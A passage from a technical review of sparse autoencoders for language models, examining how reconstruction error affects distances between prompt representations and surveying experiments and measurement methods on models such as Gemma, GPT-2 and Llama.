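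One of their experiments compares SAE codes with raw activations. They assigned words such as "apple" and "car" to the points of a small graph, took a 500-step random walk through it, and gave the model the resulting list of words. Plotting the activations along their two main directions of variation showed the shape of the graph, but the same plot of the SAE codes showed it only partially. They plotted the codes rather than the reconstructions, so the missing structure could be in the error, or it could be in the reconstructions but hidden by the way the codes represent it.

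Bolik and colleagues tested whether overlap between active latents groups words the way people do. They took categories such as birds, and ratings of how typical each member is, from classic psychology studies. They put each word in the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents were active on the word's tokens. They clustered the words by the Jaccard similarity of these latents and, separately, by the cosine similarity of the original activations, then scored both results against the human categories. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives the best layer's score for each SAE variant.

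| Model | Cosine similarity of activations | Jaccard similarity, range over SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.379–0.463 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.391–0.470 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.367–0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.357–0.461 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.271–0.444 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.304 | 0.217–0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.295–0.297 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |

Thirty-one of the 35 SAEs scored below the activations. The four exceptions were all Gemma SAEs from the group with the most active latents (a target of 60 to 150). With only six SAEs for each Gemma model, some of the exceptions could also be luck.

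Sparser codes may preserve less of the similarity between inputs. Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, compared several methods of turning images into codes of zeros and ones. The methods that best preserved the similarities between images produced less sparse codes.

Within categories, neither measure agreed with human ratings of typicality. The rankings from Jaccard similarity correlated positively with those from cosine similarity at the same layer, but the correlation was well below 1. This experiment can't determine how much of the difference between the two rankings comes from reconstruction error, because Jaccard similarity also ignores the latents' values and the angles between latents.

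### What an added adjective does to a noun's latents

One might expect the prompt "This is a yellow shovel" to keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues confirmed that SAEs can behave this way on artificial activations made by adding known features together. When they combined two features, the active latents were nearly those of the first feature plus those of the second, with overlap scores typically between 0.8 and 1.0 for wide enough SAEs.

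They then made 200 sequences of real prompts, each starting with a noun and adding up to five adjectives one at a time. In each prompt, they examined the latents on the noun. Between 20% and 60% of the latents that were active for the bare noun were no longer active when adjectives came before it. The loss was larger in deeper layers, where a single adjective deactivated about half of the noun's latents. The first adjective usually had the largest effect, and going from one adjective to five raised the loss by roughly 20 percentage points.

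A TopK SAE has a fixed number of active latents, so if the adjective activates ten new ones, ten others have to switch off. But most of the SAEs in this experiment were JumpReLU SAEs, which have no such limit, and they lost similar numbers of latents.

Bolik and colleagues considered two other explanations, one of which is interference, where the directions of new latents overlap with those of old ones and lower the old latents' scores. They simulated this by adding random latent directions to the noun's activation. In Gemma's early and middle layers, this removed about as many latents as real adjectives did, but it did not reproduce the increasing loss of latents in deeper layers.

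The other is feature absorption, in which a specific latent, say for coloured tools, replaces a general one for tools. The Gemma SAEs were trained with a method designed to reduce absorption, yet they lost latents at about the same rate as the other SAEs. Both effects may contribute, but neither seems to explain most of the loss.

Some of the change is probably real, because the noun's activation depends on the words before it and should move when an adjective is added. The fraction of lost latents does not show whether the activation moved far or only far enough to push many latents below their thresholds.

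### Whether the lost components pass into the error

Bolik and colleagues also ran the same SAE on the activations of earlier layers, and found that in the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the model. They then looked at these latents' pre-threshold scores at the noun, where the latents were now off. About 80% of the scores were near zero, which for JumpReLU SAEs means closer to zero than the latent's own threshold.

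This range covers two very different cases. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 2.5 and a value of 3 for the bare noun, and no other latent overlaps with it. If the adjective lowers its score to 2, the activation changes by 1 along the latent's direction, but the code changes by 3. The remaining 2 units are still in the activation and go into the error. If the score falls to 0.1, the activation changes by 2.9, and almost nothing goes into the error. The latent would count as lost and near zero in both cases.

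Other latents could also represent the lost component. If a "yellow shovel" latent points in nearly the same direction as the "shovel" latent it replaces, the reconstruction barely changes and the error doesn't grow. The Jaccard similarity falls in all of these cases, but the reconstruction error grows substantially in only one.

The differences between models may come partly from their SAEs' activation functions. In Mistral, nearly all previously active lost latents had negative scores. The Mistral SAEs use ReLU, which switches a latent off only when its score is zero or below. Bolik and colleagues counted only scores between −0.1 and 0.1 as near zero for these SAEs, so almost any lost latent would count as negative.

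In GPT-2, neither negative nor near-zero scores were common among these latents, which suggests that most scores were above 0.1. The GPT-2 SAEs use TopK, which drops even a high score if enough others are higher. These latents are therefore the best candidates for components that are still in the activation but have moved into the reconstruction error. I inferred this from the scores, because Bolik and colleagues did not measure that error.

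### The same request in a different wrapper

Adding unrelated text to a prompt can change its latents more than replacing one of its words. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, used 27 SAEs for eight language models and 1,000 short prompts, such as one about a woman named Maya buying jazz concert tickets. They changed each prompt in six ways, with up to 15 variants of each, and compared the latents at the last token of a phrase that appeared in every variant.

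| Change to the prompt | Jaccard similarity | Active latents that are new |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence added | 0.38 | 46% |
| Competing task added | 0.36 | 49% |
| Instruction about how to answer added | 0.39 | 45% |
| Formatting such as "Prompt:" added | 0.38 | 50% |
| Punctuation inserted | 0.69 | 20% |
| Word replaced by a similar one | 0.78 | 13% |

Most of the latents stay active when "Olivia" replaces "Maya", even though the swap changes what the prompt says. Adding an unrelated sentence activates new latents, which make up nearly half of the active ones, without changing the request.

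For scale, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared the latents active on the last token of 300 sentences in Gemma 3 27B. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.73 for the same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic script, 0.63 for an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 for a Serbian sentence and its Russian translation. It was 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. Putting a request in a wrapper therefore seems to change the latents about as much as paraphrasing it in another language, though the comparison is rough because Mei and Ma used different SAEs and prompts.

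Mei and Ma also developed a score that selects up to 20 latents per prompt that change strongly and in a consistent direction. On new variants of the same prompt and type of change, these latents moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen latents from the same candidate pool. The changes are therefore largely systematic, and averaging over several versions of the same wrapper would not remove them. This does not establish whether a wrapper moves the same latents in different prompts. If it does, its effect should partly cancel when both prompts have the wrapper.

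Many latents can change without altering the information a user needs. In a separate test, Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers on SAE codes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The six kinds of change altered only 4.2% to 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions. A search based on overlapping active latents could therefore place two versions of a harmful request far apart, even though a classifier using the same codes would usually give both the same label.

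Mei and Ma tracked only latent activations, not the reconstruction error. Their results therefore do not show how far the full activation moved, or whether a switched-off latent's component remained in the activation as part of the error. A Jaccard similarity of 0.38 could occur with either a large or a fairly small change in the full activation.

Making features less likely to switch off does not necessarily improve comparisons between prompts. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that rare features in TopK SAEs stayed active on a paraphrase of the same text in 69% of cases, and in 75.5% after a repair meant to make them more stable. But they were also active on a paraphrase of a different text in 45% of cases before the repair and 51% after it. Telling related prompts from unrelated ones depends more on the gap between these true and false matches than on stability alone,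 and the repair widened that gap only from about 24 to 25 percentage points.

### Why subtraction should come after encoding

Subtracting two prompts' activations and running the SAE on the difference gives misleading results about which features separate the prompts. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explained why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* People add steering vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour. These vectors are usually average differences between contrasting prompts, like the negation vector of Nguyen and colleagues, and the same objections apply to the difference between a single pair of prompts.

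The encoder's scores for an activation are W(x − b) + c. If one subtracts the scores of two activations, the constants cancel and WΔx is left. But if one gives the encoder the difference itself, the scores are

WΔx + (c − Wb)

The constant in brackets suits full activations, which are much longer than most differences, so it can dominate the result.

Mayne and colleagues showed this in an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, using a Gemma Scope SAE and a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The strongest latent had a value of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for a vector of zeros, and four of the five strongest latents were the same in both cases. If the length of such a code were used as a distance, a prompt's distance from itself would be at least 99 instead of 0, because comparing a prompt with itself gives a vector of zeros.

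Scaling up the difference does not solve the problem, because subtraction removes components that activations have regardless of the text, and scaling does not restore them. The encoder's constants compensate for these components. The strongest latent in the test had a constant of 86.2, which offset a strongly negative component of ordinary activations.

The other objection is that latent values can't be negative. If a feature is stronger in the second prompt than in the first, its coefficient in the difference should be negative, but the SAE sets it to zero. Of the latents active on either side of the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the side the steering vector points away from, so the SAE would miss about half of the relevant features.

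A negative coefficient can also appear as a positive value of the wrong latent. In one case, a latent was strongly active only on the prompts that the steering vector points away from. Another latent, whose direction had a cosine of −0.82 with the first, was rarely active on either set of prompts. But moving away from the first direction means moving towards the second, so the SAE's decomposition of the steering vector included the second latent. Swapping the prompts in the subtraction can also activate a different set of latents instead of reversing the signs.

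Mayne and colleagues suggested encoding each activation and then subtracting the codes, though they did not test this. Both inputs to the SAE are then ordinary activations, the encoder's constants work as intended, and the difference Δz can have negative entries. However, each encoding has its own error, and DΔz leaves out the difference between the two errors.

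## Which standard a feature distance should be judged against

A feature distance can only be biased relative to some true distance. The calculations so far have used the distance between the two full activations as the true distance, but two other standards are also reasonable. One is the distance between the features that the language model represents, which an SAE only approximates. The other is the difference between the model's responses to the two prompts.

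Whether a feature distance counts as accurate can depend on the standard chosen. Suppose two prompts have the same reconstruction, and their activations differ only in a component that the model's later layers ignore. The SAE has lost the entire distance between the activations, but zero is the correct distance if the standard is the model's output.

### The distance between full activations

Anyone can compute this distance exactly without using an SAE or deciding what counts as a feature. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) gives another argument for it, based on linear readouts. A linear readout predicts something about a prompt, such as its sentiment, from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Deshpande fits readouts by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, once on a set of activations and once on their reconstructions. The two fits give the same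 predictions for every possible target if and only if the inner products between reconstructions equal those between the corresponding activations.

The squared distance between two activations is ‖x₁‖² + ‖x₂‖² − 2x₁·x₂, so equal inner products mean equal distances. If every linear readout must be preserved, the raw distances must be too.

When a reconstruction loses information, raw distance gives large directions much more weight than readouts do. Deshpande analyzes a simplified case where the reconstruction keeps some directions in full and drops the others. If the activations along a dropped direction have total squared length s, dropping that direction adds s to the squared error but only (s/(s + c))² to the difference in readouts, where c depends on the ridge penalty. With c = 1, raising s from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the added squared error by 100, while the added readout difference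 rises only from 0.83 to 1.00. A direction like PC1 can therefore dominate raw distances while mattering no more to readouts than many smaller directions.

### The distance between underlying features

In matrix form, the linear representation hypothesis is x = Av, where the columns of A are the m feature directions and v lists the feature values. The squared distance between two prompts is then

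‖Δx‖² = Δvᵀ(AᵀA)Δv

The formula for reconstructions had the same form, with the decoder D in place of A. In that case, ignoring the angles between latents counted as a flaw of code distances. Under the feature standard, including the angles is a flaw of raw distance, because they are a side effect of fitting many features into few dimensions.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, develop this objection for comparisons between two networks. One common method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), runs both networks on the same inputs, computes the similarity of every pair of inputs within each network, and correlates the two sets of similarities. Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), also compares the two sets of pairwise similarities. Let G₁ and G₂ be the matrices AᵀA for the two networks. If the features are uncorrelated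 and have mean zero and equal variance, both scores are approximately

Tr(G₁G₂) / √(Tr(G₁²) Tr(G₂²))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is the cosine similarity between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. It depends only on how the networks arrange their features, even though both networks represent exactly the same ones.

If each network's feature directions are drawn independently at random from a normal distribution, the score is about d/(d + m + 1) for d dimensions and m features. Liu and colleagues simulated networks with 1,000 features, and the scores closely matched their predictions. A third method, which predicts one network's activations from the other's by linear regression, behaved similarly. With 8 active features per input, about 39 dimensions (up to a constant factor) are enough to make the features recoverable in principle. For two such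 networks with identical features, the formula gives a score of only about 0.04.

The scores can rank a pair of networks that shares fewer features as more similar than a pair that shares more. For example, extending the random-direction formula gives 0.20 for two networks with 450 and 150 dimensions that share all of their 1,000 features, but 0.22 for two networks with 450 dimensions each that share only 70%. These sizes match one of the paper's simulations.

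Liu and colleagues then compared recovered features instead of activations. In artificial data, SAEs trained with access to the true features restored the regression score to nearly 1 wherever recovery was possible. SAEs trained only on the activations gave scores almost as high, and far higher than comparing the activations directly.

Their evidence from real networks is weaker. They compared layers of the vision models DINO and CLIP, and in most cases one network's latents predicted the other's activations better than its raw activations did. But they trained the SAEs jointly, so that each network's latents could also reconstruct the other network's activations. Training a nonlinear encoder for this task would tend to improve its score whether or not it found the true features.

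### Two prompts in one network

The low scores between networks arise because each network has its own arrangement of directions. Two prompts in the same model share one arrangement, so the result doesn't carry over directly. One can adapt it by letting the second "network" be an ideal one that gives every feature its own dimension. The formula then gives the correlation, over pairs of unrelated prompts, between raw inner products and feature inner products. For random directions of length one, it is about

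√(d / (d + m))

With the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B and an assumed 16,384 features, the correlation is 0.35. It is this low because unrelated prompts are all about equally dissimilar. Under these assumptions, their true cosine similarities typically differ from zero by only 0.008. Overlap between feature directions shifts each raw similarity from its true value by about 0.02, which is enough to scramble the order of unrelated prompts but far too little to hide a related pair whose true similarity is 0.5.

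Liu and colleagues explain that features are guaranteed to be recoverable when they are sparse and the map from features to activations approximately preserves distances between sparse vectors. If two prompts each have few active features, they also differ in few features. When these conditions hold, the distance between the prompts' raw activations therefore already approximates the distance between their features.

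Related features often have similar directions, so raw distance differs more from feature distance than it would if the directions were random. This difference is not necessarily a flaw. Suppose three prompts differ only in mentioning Monday, Tuesday or a volcano, and each of these is a separate feature with a value of 1. By feature distance, each pair of prompts is 1.41 apart. If the directions for Monday and Tuesday are close together, then by raw distance the Monday and Tuesday prompts are closer to each other than to the volcano prompt, which is what most people would want.

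Feature distance also depends on how finely one divides the features. A prompt about a hammer and a prompt about a drill have a distance of zero if "tool" is one feature, but 1.41 if "hand tool" and "power tool" are separate features. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different sets of features. Unless there is a basis other than the SAE for deciding which set is right, the feature standard doesn't give a single true distance.

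### Whether the argument survives imperfect recovery

When features can't be fully recovered, Liu and colleagues count the resulting loss of similarity as a real difference between networks, since one network may be unable to separate features that the other can. This reasoning doesn't apply to most SAE errors, because the activation still contains what the SAE leaves out. A linear map of the activation can often predict about half of the error. The loss of similarity is then a limitation of the SAE, and the language model may still use the missing part.

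To estimate how much an SAE can miss before features lose their advantage, suppose it recovers a fraction q of the features exactly and misses the rest, with the same assumptions about features as before. Over pairs of unrelated prompts, similarities computed from the recovered features have a correlation of √q with the true similarities. This is higher than the correlation for raw similarities whenever q is greater than d/(d + m), which is 12% in the Gemma example. An SAE that recovers three quarters of the features would have a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.35 for raw similarities.

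For closely related prompts, raw distance is more accurate than recovered distance. If two prompts differ in a single feature, the raw distance between them is exactly right when feature directions have length one, whatever the angles between those directions. The recovered distance is right if that feature is recovered and zero if it is missed, so when q is three quarters, a quarter of such pairs become identical. Imperfectly recovered features are therefore still the better choice for mapping a varied collection of prompts, but not for telling near neighbours apart.

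This calculation favours the SAE, because real latents also switch on and off in ways that features would not. It assumes that many equally important features vary independently. If a few features dominated, true similarity would vary more across pairs of unrelated prompts, and overlap would distort raw distances less. This may partly explain why raw activations matched human categories better than overlapping latents did for most of the SAEs Bolik and colleagues tested.

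### The difference in the model's output

The third standard compares what the model does with the two prompts. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the usual measure of how much two such predictions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the two predictions give to a token, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the predictions are identical.

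This standard ignores any difference that the model doesn't use, but a single prediction is a narrow test. "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" should both lead to "Paris", so their outputs are close. "The capital of Germany is" asks the same kind of question as the first prompt but has a very different output. Comparing longer continuations would show more of what the model has understood.

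The output also depends on more than the prompt vector. Later layers can draw on the activations of earlier tokens, so two prompts with similar last-token activations at a middle layer can produce different outputs. Most of the relevant experiments therefore use one prompt at a time, replacing an activation with its reconstruction, leaving everything else in place, and measuring how the output changes. This shows whether the model uses what the SAE leaves out, which is a necessary step towards judging distances, but it doesn't measure the distance between two prompts.

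### The 2024 dispute over SAE errors

The dispute began in March 2024, when an experiment on GPT-2 small compared SAE reconstructions with random points at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. If SAE errors were that much more harmful than expected from their length, even a proportionally small error could hide important differences between prompts.

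Later the same year, Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the result but questioned the comparison with random directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They tried two more realistic directions. One was the difference between two real activations taken from other text, and the other was the difference between two artificial activations with the same mean and pattern of variation as real ones. Steps in these directions changed the predictions about as much as SAE errors of the same length did. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers.

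The first of these directions is the same kind of vector as Δx, the difference between two prompts' activations. The result therefore suggests that reconstruction error affects the model about as much as an ordinary difference between activations of the same size, which makes it neither unusually harmful nor harmless noise.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested reconstructions in another way. They took ten-token prompts and gradually moved the last token's activation at layer 1 towards a target. The activations in the final layer changed slowly at first, then abruptly. The table gives the average point at which the change was steepest.

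| Target | Distance moved | Share of the way to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 | 51.6% |
| The reconstruction of a real activation | 20.7 | 53.3% |
| A random point with realistic variation | 26.2 | 65.0% |

By this test, reconstructions behave almost like real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues attribute the small delay to information lost in reconstruction. But the test shows only that the model responds to a reconstruction as it would to some real activation. A reconstruction that matched a slightly different prompt would also pass, and if two prompts had the same reconstruction, it would pass for both.

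The slow start matters for comparing prompts. When the target was a real activation, the steepest change usually came between 30% and 70% of the way there. A typical error is √(FVU/2) times as long as the distance between two unrelated activations, which is 22% of that distance for an FVU of 0.10 and 35% for an FVU of 0.25. An error of 22% would usually be too small to reach the abrupt change, but one of 35% could reach it. This is a rough estimate from one early layer of one small model.

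Paraphrases may be close enough to fall entirely within the range where the model's output changes slowly. If so, the model's outputs for them are almost the same, and an SAE that gives them the same reconstruction is nearly right by the output standard, even though it loses all of the raw distance between them. However, part of this pattern may depend on the measure. Giglemiani and colleagues found that KL divergence rises in a step even when the activation moves in a straight line right before the model's final stage, where no later layers could cause it, so they relied on distances in the final layer.

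Engels and colleagues tested how the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's output. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they replaced activations with the reconstruction plus one of the two parts and measured the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the actual next token. Adding back either part recovered some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to the part's size, so neither can safely be ignored as noise. The linear error may have had a slightly larger effect than its size implied.

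These 2024 findings are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 small is very small by current standards and the SAEs in the first two experiments predate the TopK and JumpReLU designs described earlier. Their lasting conclusion is that SAE errors, on average, have about the effect expected for their length. Work from 2026 shows how far individual SAEs can depart from that average.

### Equal errors with different effects

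An SAE with larger errors can preserve the model's behaviour better. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) selected several layers of a model and used a linear map to predict each layer's activations from those of the previous selected layer. They trained the SAE for each later layer only on the part of the activations that the map did not predict. In Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs left 14–22% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10–18% for ordinary SAEs.

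But when Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at all four selected layers with reconstructions of the model's original activations, the new SAEs changed the loss less at every level of sparsity. When each replacement also altered the inputs to the later SAEs, the new SAEs did better only with 160 or more active latents. In most of these comparisons, choosing the SAE with the lower FVU would have meant choosing the one that changed the loss more.

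Removing part of an activation can even improve the model's predictions. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained an SAE on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, choosing for each token the layer that most affected the prediction. With 64 active latents, this SAE's reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20 relative to the original activations, while those of an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. This SAE did better on loss even though its normalised squared error was larger, at 0.24 compared with 0.13 for the TopK SAE.

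To explain this, Zeng and colleagues split the error into a part along the prediction gradient, the direction in which a small step would most improve the prediction, and a part at right angles to it. Adding the first part back to the reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.11, while adding the second raised it by 0.33. A very small step at right angles to the gradient would leave the loss unchanged, so the second result also shows that errors are too large for a gradient to predict their effects.

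These reconstructions lower the loss, but that doesn't make them more faithful to the model. Their KL divergence from the model's original predictions was 4.5 times that of the TopK SAE. When Zeng and colleagues retrained the decoder to match the original predictions, the divergence fell by 80% and the improvement in loss disappeared. The SAE had improved the model's accuracy by changing its predictions. KL divergence is therefore the better standard for judging whether features capture how the model represents prompts, because loss also rewards corrections to the model's mistakes.

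Two SAEs with the same FVU can preserve different distances. Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have equally sparse codes and equal squared errors while each preserves a readout that the other distorts. Suppose topic and tone account for the same amount of variance, and one SAE loses only topic while another loses only tone. Their FVUs are equal, but two prompts that differ only in tone have the correct distance under the first SAE and a distance of zero under the second.

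Deshpande also trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with an extra loss term that penalises changes in readouts. In three pairs of runs, this reduced the distortion of readouts by 10.6–11.4%, while the reconstruction error stayed within about 0.3% of the ordinary SAE's. About two thirds of randomly chosen readouts clearly improved, but others got worse. The new SAEs also did worse on a test of whether the model could still work out which person in a sentence receives something.

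The result is uneven because preserving raw distances perfectly doesn't guarantee the right output. For example, rotating all activations by the same amount preserves every distance and every refitted readout, but gives the model's later layers inputs they can't process correctly. Deshpande therefore keeps ordinary squared error in the training loss.

Per-prompt reconstruction error is also a poor predictor of whether the effects of individual latents add up. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed different subsets of a prompt's 16 strongest latents and measured how the model's answer changed. They then tried to predict these changes by adding up the effects of single latents. With six SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, each prompt's FVU had correlations between −0.11 and 0.03 with two kinds of mistake in these predictions: getting the direction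 of a change wrong, and failing to pick the best combination of latents.

Ma and colleagues left the reconstruction error in the activation throughout, so they didn't test whether removing it matters. Their results are better evidence on whether latents are sensible units for comparing prompts than on the effect of the error. In all 18 combinations of model and task in their main experiments, adding up single effects worked better for SAE latents than for rotated directions that covered the same part of the activation. This suggests that SAE directions correspond to something in the model's computation, which supports the feature standard.

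### Which standard fits which use

Raw distance is the right standard when features stand in for activations, as in searching for similar prompts, removing near-duplicates or clustering. The full activations could be used for these tasks instead, so any difference from them is error introduced by the SAE. If PC1 mostly reflects massive activations, it makes sense to remove it from both sides of the comparison first. Raw distance is also the safest standard for close pairs, where a single missed feature can erase the whole difference. For a known readout, such as a sentiment classifier, comparing its accuracy on activations and reconstructions is more informative than any general distance.

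Feature distance is suitable for asking which concepts two prompts share and for comparing models whose activations have different coordinates. In artificial data, it has a true value. In a real language model, nobody has a complete list of features, so we can't measure how far a code distance is from the true feature distance. The best available check, though a weak one, is whether SAEs of different sizes or from different training runs place the same prompts close together.

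A feature distance used to predict behaviour, such as whether a model will refuse both a harmful request and a disguised version of it, should be judged against the model's outputs. Disguising a request can replace many of its active latents, as in Mei and Ma's experiments, but the resulting large code distance would be misleading if the model responds to both versions in the same way. Two prompts with nearly identical features also shouldn't be treated as interchangeable if the model refuses only one of them.

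## Ways to measure and recover the missing part

Anyone with a language model, an SAE for one of its layers and a set of prompts can measure the error share directly. The calculation is short, but the result depends on how one builds the prompt vectors and which pairs one compares.

### Preparing the vectors

The layer must match the SAE, and the token position or pooling method must be the same for every prompt. Every prompt should also have the same formatting, since a wrapper or a start marker can change the activation. The error e for each prompt is the activation x minus the reconstruction r. If the SAE rescales its input, r must be returned to the original scale before the subtraction. For a mean over tokens, x, r and e should be averaged separately, leaving out the first token if it has a massive activation.

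The next step is to remove PC1. Delisle and Tan computed it by subtracting the mean from 50,000 token activations and taking the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Removing PC1 from a pair means replacing Δx with Δx − (v₁·Δx)v₁, where v₁ is the unit vector along PC1, and doing the same to Δr and Δe.

PC1 should come from ordinary running text, not from the prompts themselves. In a collection of 100 recipes and 100 contracts, the direction of greatest variation may be the difference between cooking and law, and removing it would delete the main thing that separates the prompts. Reporting results with and without PC1 is safest. If the two sets of results are close, massive activations have little influence on the results for these prompts.

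### Three terms for three kinds of pair

One way to measure the missing part is to compute ‖Δx‖², ‖Δr‖², ‖Δe‖² and 2Δr·Δe for each pair of prompts, average each term over the pairs, and divide the average of ‖Δe‖² by the average of ‖Δx‖². For each pair, the last three terms must add up to the first, so checking the sum can catch mistakes such as a forgotten rescaling.

Averaging the shares of individual pairs gives close pairs as much weight as distant ones, so the result can differ from the errors' share of the total squared distance. Suppose one pair has a squared distance of 1 and an error term of 0.9, and another has a squared distance of 99 and an error term of 19.8. The errors make up 21% of the total squared distance, but the average of the two shares, 90% and 20%, is 55%.

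An evaluation needs separate results for random pairs, pairs on the same topic and paraphrases. The numbers below are invented. They assume that PC1 has been removed, and they are scaled so that the average squared distance between random prompts is 100.

| Kind of pair | Squared raw distance | Reconstruction term | Error term | Cross term | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 76 | 22 | 2 | 22% |
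| Same topic | 60 | 42 | 16 | 2 | 27% |
| Paraphrases | 10 | 8 | 6 | −4 | 60% |

The share for random pairs should be close to the content FVU of the same prompt vectors, unless the errors have a large common part.

The paraphrases show why all three terms are necessary. Their errors differ a lot, but the negative cross term hides this. Their squared reconstruction distance is 80% of the raw value, a higher percentage than for the other pairs, and this ratio alone would wrongly suggest that the SAE preserves differences between paraphrases best. Small rewordings that switch latents on and off would produce this pattern. A low rank correlation between raw and reconstruction distances within the group would confirm that individual distances are unreliable.

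Specialised or unusual prompts should also have their own rows. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike the training data often have larger reconstruction errors and need more latents to describe them. If there are only a few such prompts, an average over all prompts would not show these differences.

Uncertainty estimates should treat prompts, not pairs, as the independent units. A set of 200 prompts has 19,900 pairs, but each prompt appears in 199 of them, so one odd prompt affects many pairs. Resampling the prompts with replacement and repeating the calculation gives a more realistic range.

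### Whether the same prompts remain neighbours

Ramos and colleagues point out that good reconstruction does not guarantee that similar inputs stay close together. The procedure therefore also needs a test of rankings. The simplest test is to find each prompt's ten nearest neighbours by raw distance and by reconstruction distance, then count how many appear in both lists. If the set contains paraphrases, another test is to count how often a prompt's nearest neighbour is its own paraphrase. In the invented example, this might happen for 96% of prompts with the full activations and 83% with the reconstructions.

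Two older measures, trustworthiness and continuity, also give more weight to neighbours that move more places in the distance ranking. Trustworthiness falls when prompts that were far away become near neighbours, and continuity falls when true neighbours are no longer near.

A correlation over all pairs can't replace these local tests. *ISBC* (2026) converted text embeddings of news articles into codes of 16 zeros and ones. The cosine distances before and after the conversion had a correlation of only 0.49, but 31.7% of the articles had the same code as their nearest neighbour, compared with 0.15% for a randomly chosen article. Conversely, in the retrieval experiments by Park and colleagues, the correlation of the full rankings was high, but the top results became noticeably worse.

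### Repeating the measurement with other SAEs

A result from one SAE may not hold for others. Repeating the measurement with SAEs of several widths shows whether more latents would recover the missing distance. If a wider SAE lowered the random share in the example from 22% to 18% but left the paraphrase share at 58%, a lack of latents would probably not explain the distance still missing between paraphrases.

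Comparing SAEs that differ only in their random seed is also worthwhile. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited training, reconstruction can seem to have converged while the latent directions of two runs are hardly more alike than random ones. Even in Delisle and Tan's fully trained SAEs, only 44% to 68% of latents had a close match in another run.

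Comparing distances between runs does not require matching their latents. One can compute the reconstruction distance for every pair of prompts with each SAE and check whether the SAEs rank the pairs in the same order. The raw distances remain the reference, because all the SAEs may miss the same directions.

### Keeping the error as a separate term

The only way to recover the exact distance between two prompts is to add the reconstruction error back to the decoded latents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which traces how Gemma 2 2B computes its answers, does this at each layer, so the model with SAEs inserted gives the same outputs as the original.

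For two prompts, the same idea gives an exact breakdown of the distance. Taking the inner product of Δx with both sides of Δx = DΔz + Δe gives

‖Δx‖² = Σ Δzᵢ(dᵢ·Δx) + Δe·Δx

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i. Each latent has its own contribution, the error has one, and together they add up to the squared raw distance. This splits the cross term equally between the features and the error.

In the earlier example, prompts A and C have a squared raw distance of 14. The four latents contribute 9.0, 4.0, 3.2 and 4.2, and the error contributes −6.4. The negative error contribution means that the latents alone exaggerate the difference, and the individual contributions show which latents are involved.

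Each prompt has to keep its own error. The circuit experiments compute the error on one input and hold it fixed while they change the latents, which is reasonable for studying the effect of latents. But combining prompt B's latents with prompt A's error gives a result that differs from prompt B's activation by exactly Δe.

However, the error has no interpretation. The forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* argues that such black boxes undermine the purpose of searching for interpretable circuits. The same objection applies to distances. If the error contributes 60% of the distance between two paraphrases, the breakdown is exact but explains less than half of the difference. Keeping the error also saves no storage, since it has as many entries as the activation.

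### Choosing the active latents more carefully

An SAE's encoder scores all latents in a single step, so it can't adjust one latent's score when another already covers the same part of the input. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that such an encoder can't always find the right sparse code, even when other methods can.

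Pursuit algorithms replace the encoder and leave the decoder unchanged. They choose the latent that best matches the activation, subtract its contribution, and choose the latent that best matches what remains. After each choice, they adjust the values of all the latents chosen so far. Gradient pursuit adjusts them with a step that reduces the error, while orthogonal matching pursuit calculates the best values exactly.

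For prompt C, whose activation is (0, 0, 2), the encoder chose latents 3 and 4, and their sum overshot. A pursuit algorithm that starts with latent 3 leaves a remainder of (0, 0.96, 0.72). Latent 2 matches this remainder better than latent 4 does, so the algorithm adds latent 2 instead. With values of 1.5 for latent 2 and 2.5 for latent 3, the reconstruction is exactly (0, 0, 2). The reconstruction distance between A and C falls from 5.6 to 4.1, much closer to the raw distance of 3.7.

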